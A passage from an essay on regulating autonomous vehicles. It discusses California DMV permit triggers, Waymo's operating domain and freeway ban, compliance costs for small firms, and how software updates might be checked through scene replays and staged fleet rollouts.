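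California measures speed increases in the same way. The 15 mph allowance is counted from the speed on the approved permit, so two increases of 10 mph count as 20 and need approval. The allowance is generous, because going from 35 to 50 mph doubles the braking distance. Each approval also sets a new starting point, so a company can still end up far above its original speed through a series of approvals.

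Waymo has done so, and its approved ODD is now so wide that the boundary excludes few conditions. The freeway ban is good evidence that the boundary still constrains the company, because the DMV removed a large part of the domain that Waymo wanted to keep. However, the DMV acted only after cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes, and a record of requests that regulators refused before anything went wrong would be stronger evidence. In a layered design, the outer limit also gives some protection, because a company cannot earn the right to move that limit by driving well inside the boundary.

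### Who can afford the evidence

Test miles cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. At an assumed $5 a mile for the vehicle and safety driver, 25,000 miles cost $125,000. That is about $42 per vehicle for a company with 3,000 cars and $4,167 for one with 30. The large company may also already have the data.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *New Public Comment Letter on Proposed Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) objected to the DMV's 250,000-mile requirement for heavy trucks and called some of its triggers arbitrary, including new hours, a few extra local roads or a different make of vehicle. The objection to hours is reasonable in some cases. A company that extends its service from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m. in June changes almost nothing about the driving, yet it needs the same mileage as one that adds the whole night. The DMV said the rule was meant to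 keep it and emergency crews informed, which a notice could do. But the letter is wrong if it means that hours never matter, as the hospital shuttle's missing night record shows. A better trigger would be a change in light or traffic.

Regulators have taken steps to reduce the cost. California lets heavy-truck companies drive up to 200,000 of the required 250,000 miles in other states, if conditions there are the same or comparable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines "comparable" by similarity in features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. The EU offers smaller firms priority access to its planned sandbox. Neither measure removes the advantage of a company that already has records from millions of miles of driving.

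Making compliance cheaper can also shift burdens to other people. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected when the DMV accepted industry arguments and dropped a requirement for an external indicator that would have shown emergency crews whether the vehicle was going to stay stopped. Lower fees and shared test data help small companies without this drawback. Lowering the standard of evidence does not avoid it, because a small company's cars are no safer for pedestrians than a large company's.

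### When the model changes and the boundary does not

A company can replace the software that drives the car without changing its ODD, and a software update is not one of California's seven triggers. The DMV had proposed that companies report material changes to their core safety information within 10 business days, but dropped this after companies said the meaning of "material" was unclear. It also dropped a proposal to require an amendment whenever a company changed how emergency crews interact with its vehicles, because this could delay updates that help those crews. The DMV can still request information about an update or review it when the company next applies for a larger change.

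The FDA's plans control how a maker may change the model while its intended use stays fixed. California's permits instead control changes to the operating conditions and leave most decisions about the model to the company. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns that companies may need to allow for regulatory delay when they make operational or technical changes, but a company can avoid that delay if it changes only the driving software.

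The argument for leaving updates to the company is strongest when an update fixes a danger. If every new version of the hospital shuttle's software needed 30,000 trips before release, a correction for a known fault would arrive 20 months late. But Waymo's June update did not keep its cars out of closed lanes, which shows that a fix can pass a company's own tests and still be inadequate.

A bank's agent profile can lapse when the model changes, which is safer but could be unworkable for software that changes weekly. The EU AI Act takes a middle course for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. It requires a new assessment if an unplanned change affects compliance, but not for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

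A car company could do something similar without repeating its whole test programme. Before each release, it could run the new software on a fixed set of recorded scenes, including every past failure, and compare the results with those of the version the regulator approved. It could then install the update on 1% of the fleet and keep the old version ready to restore. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, those 30 cars would drive a total of 3,000 miles a day. A new fault that appears once in 1,000 miles would probably show up on the first day, but one that appears once in a million miles would take nearly a year on average to show up.
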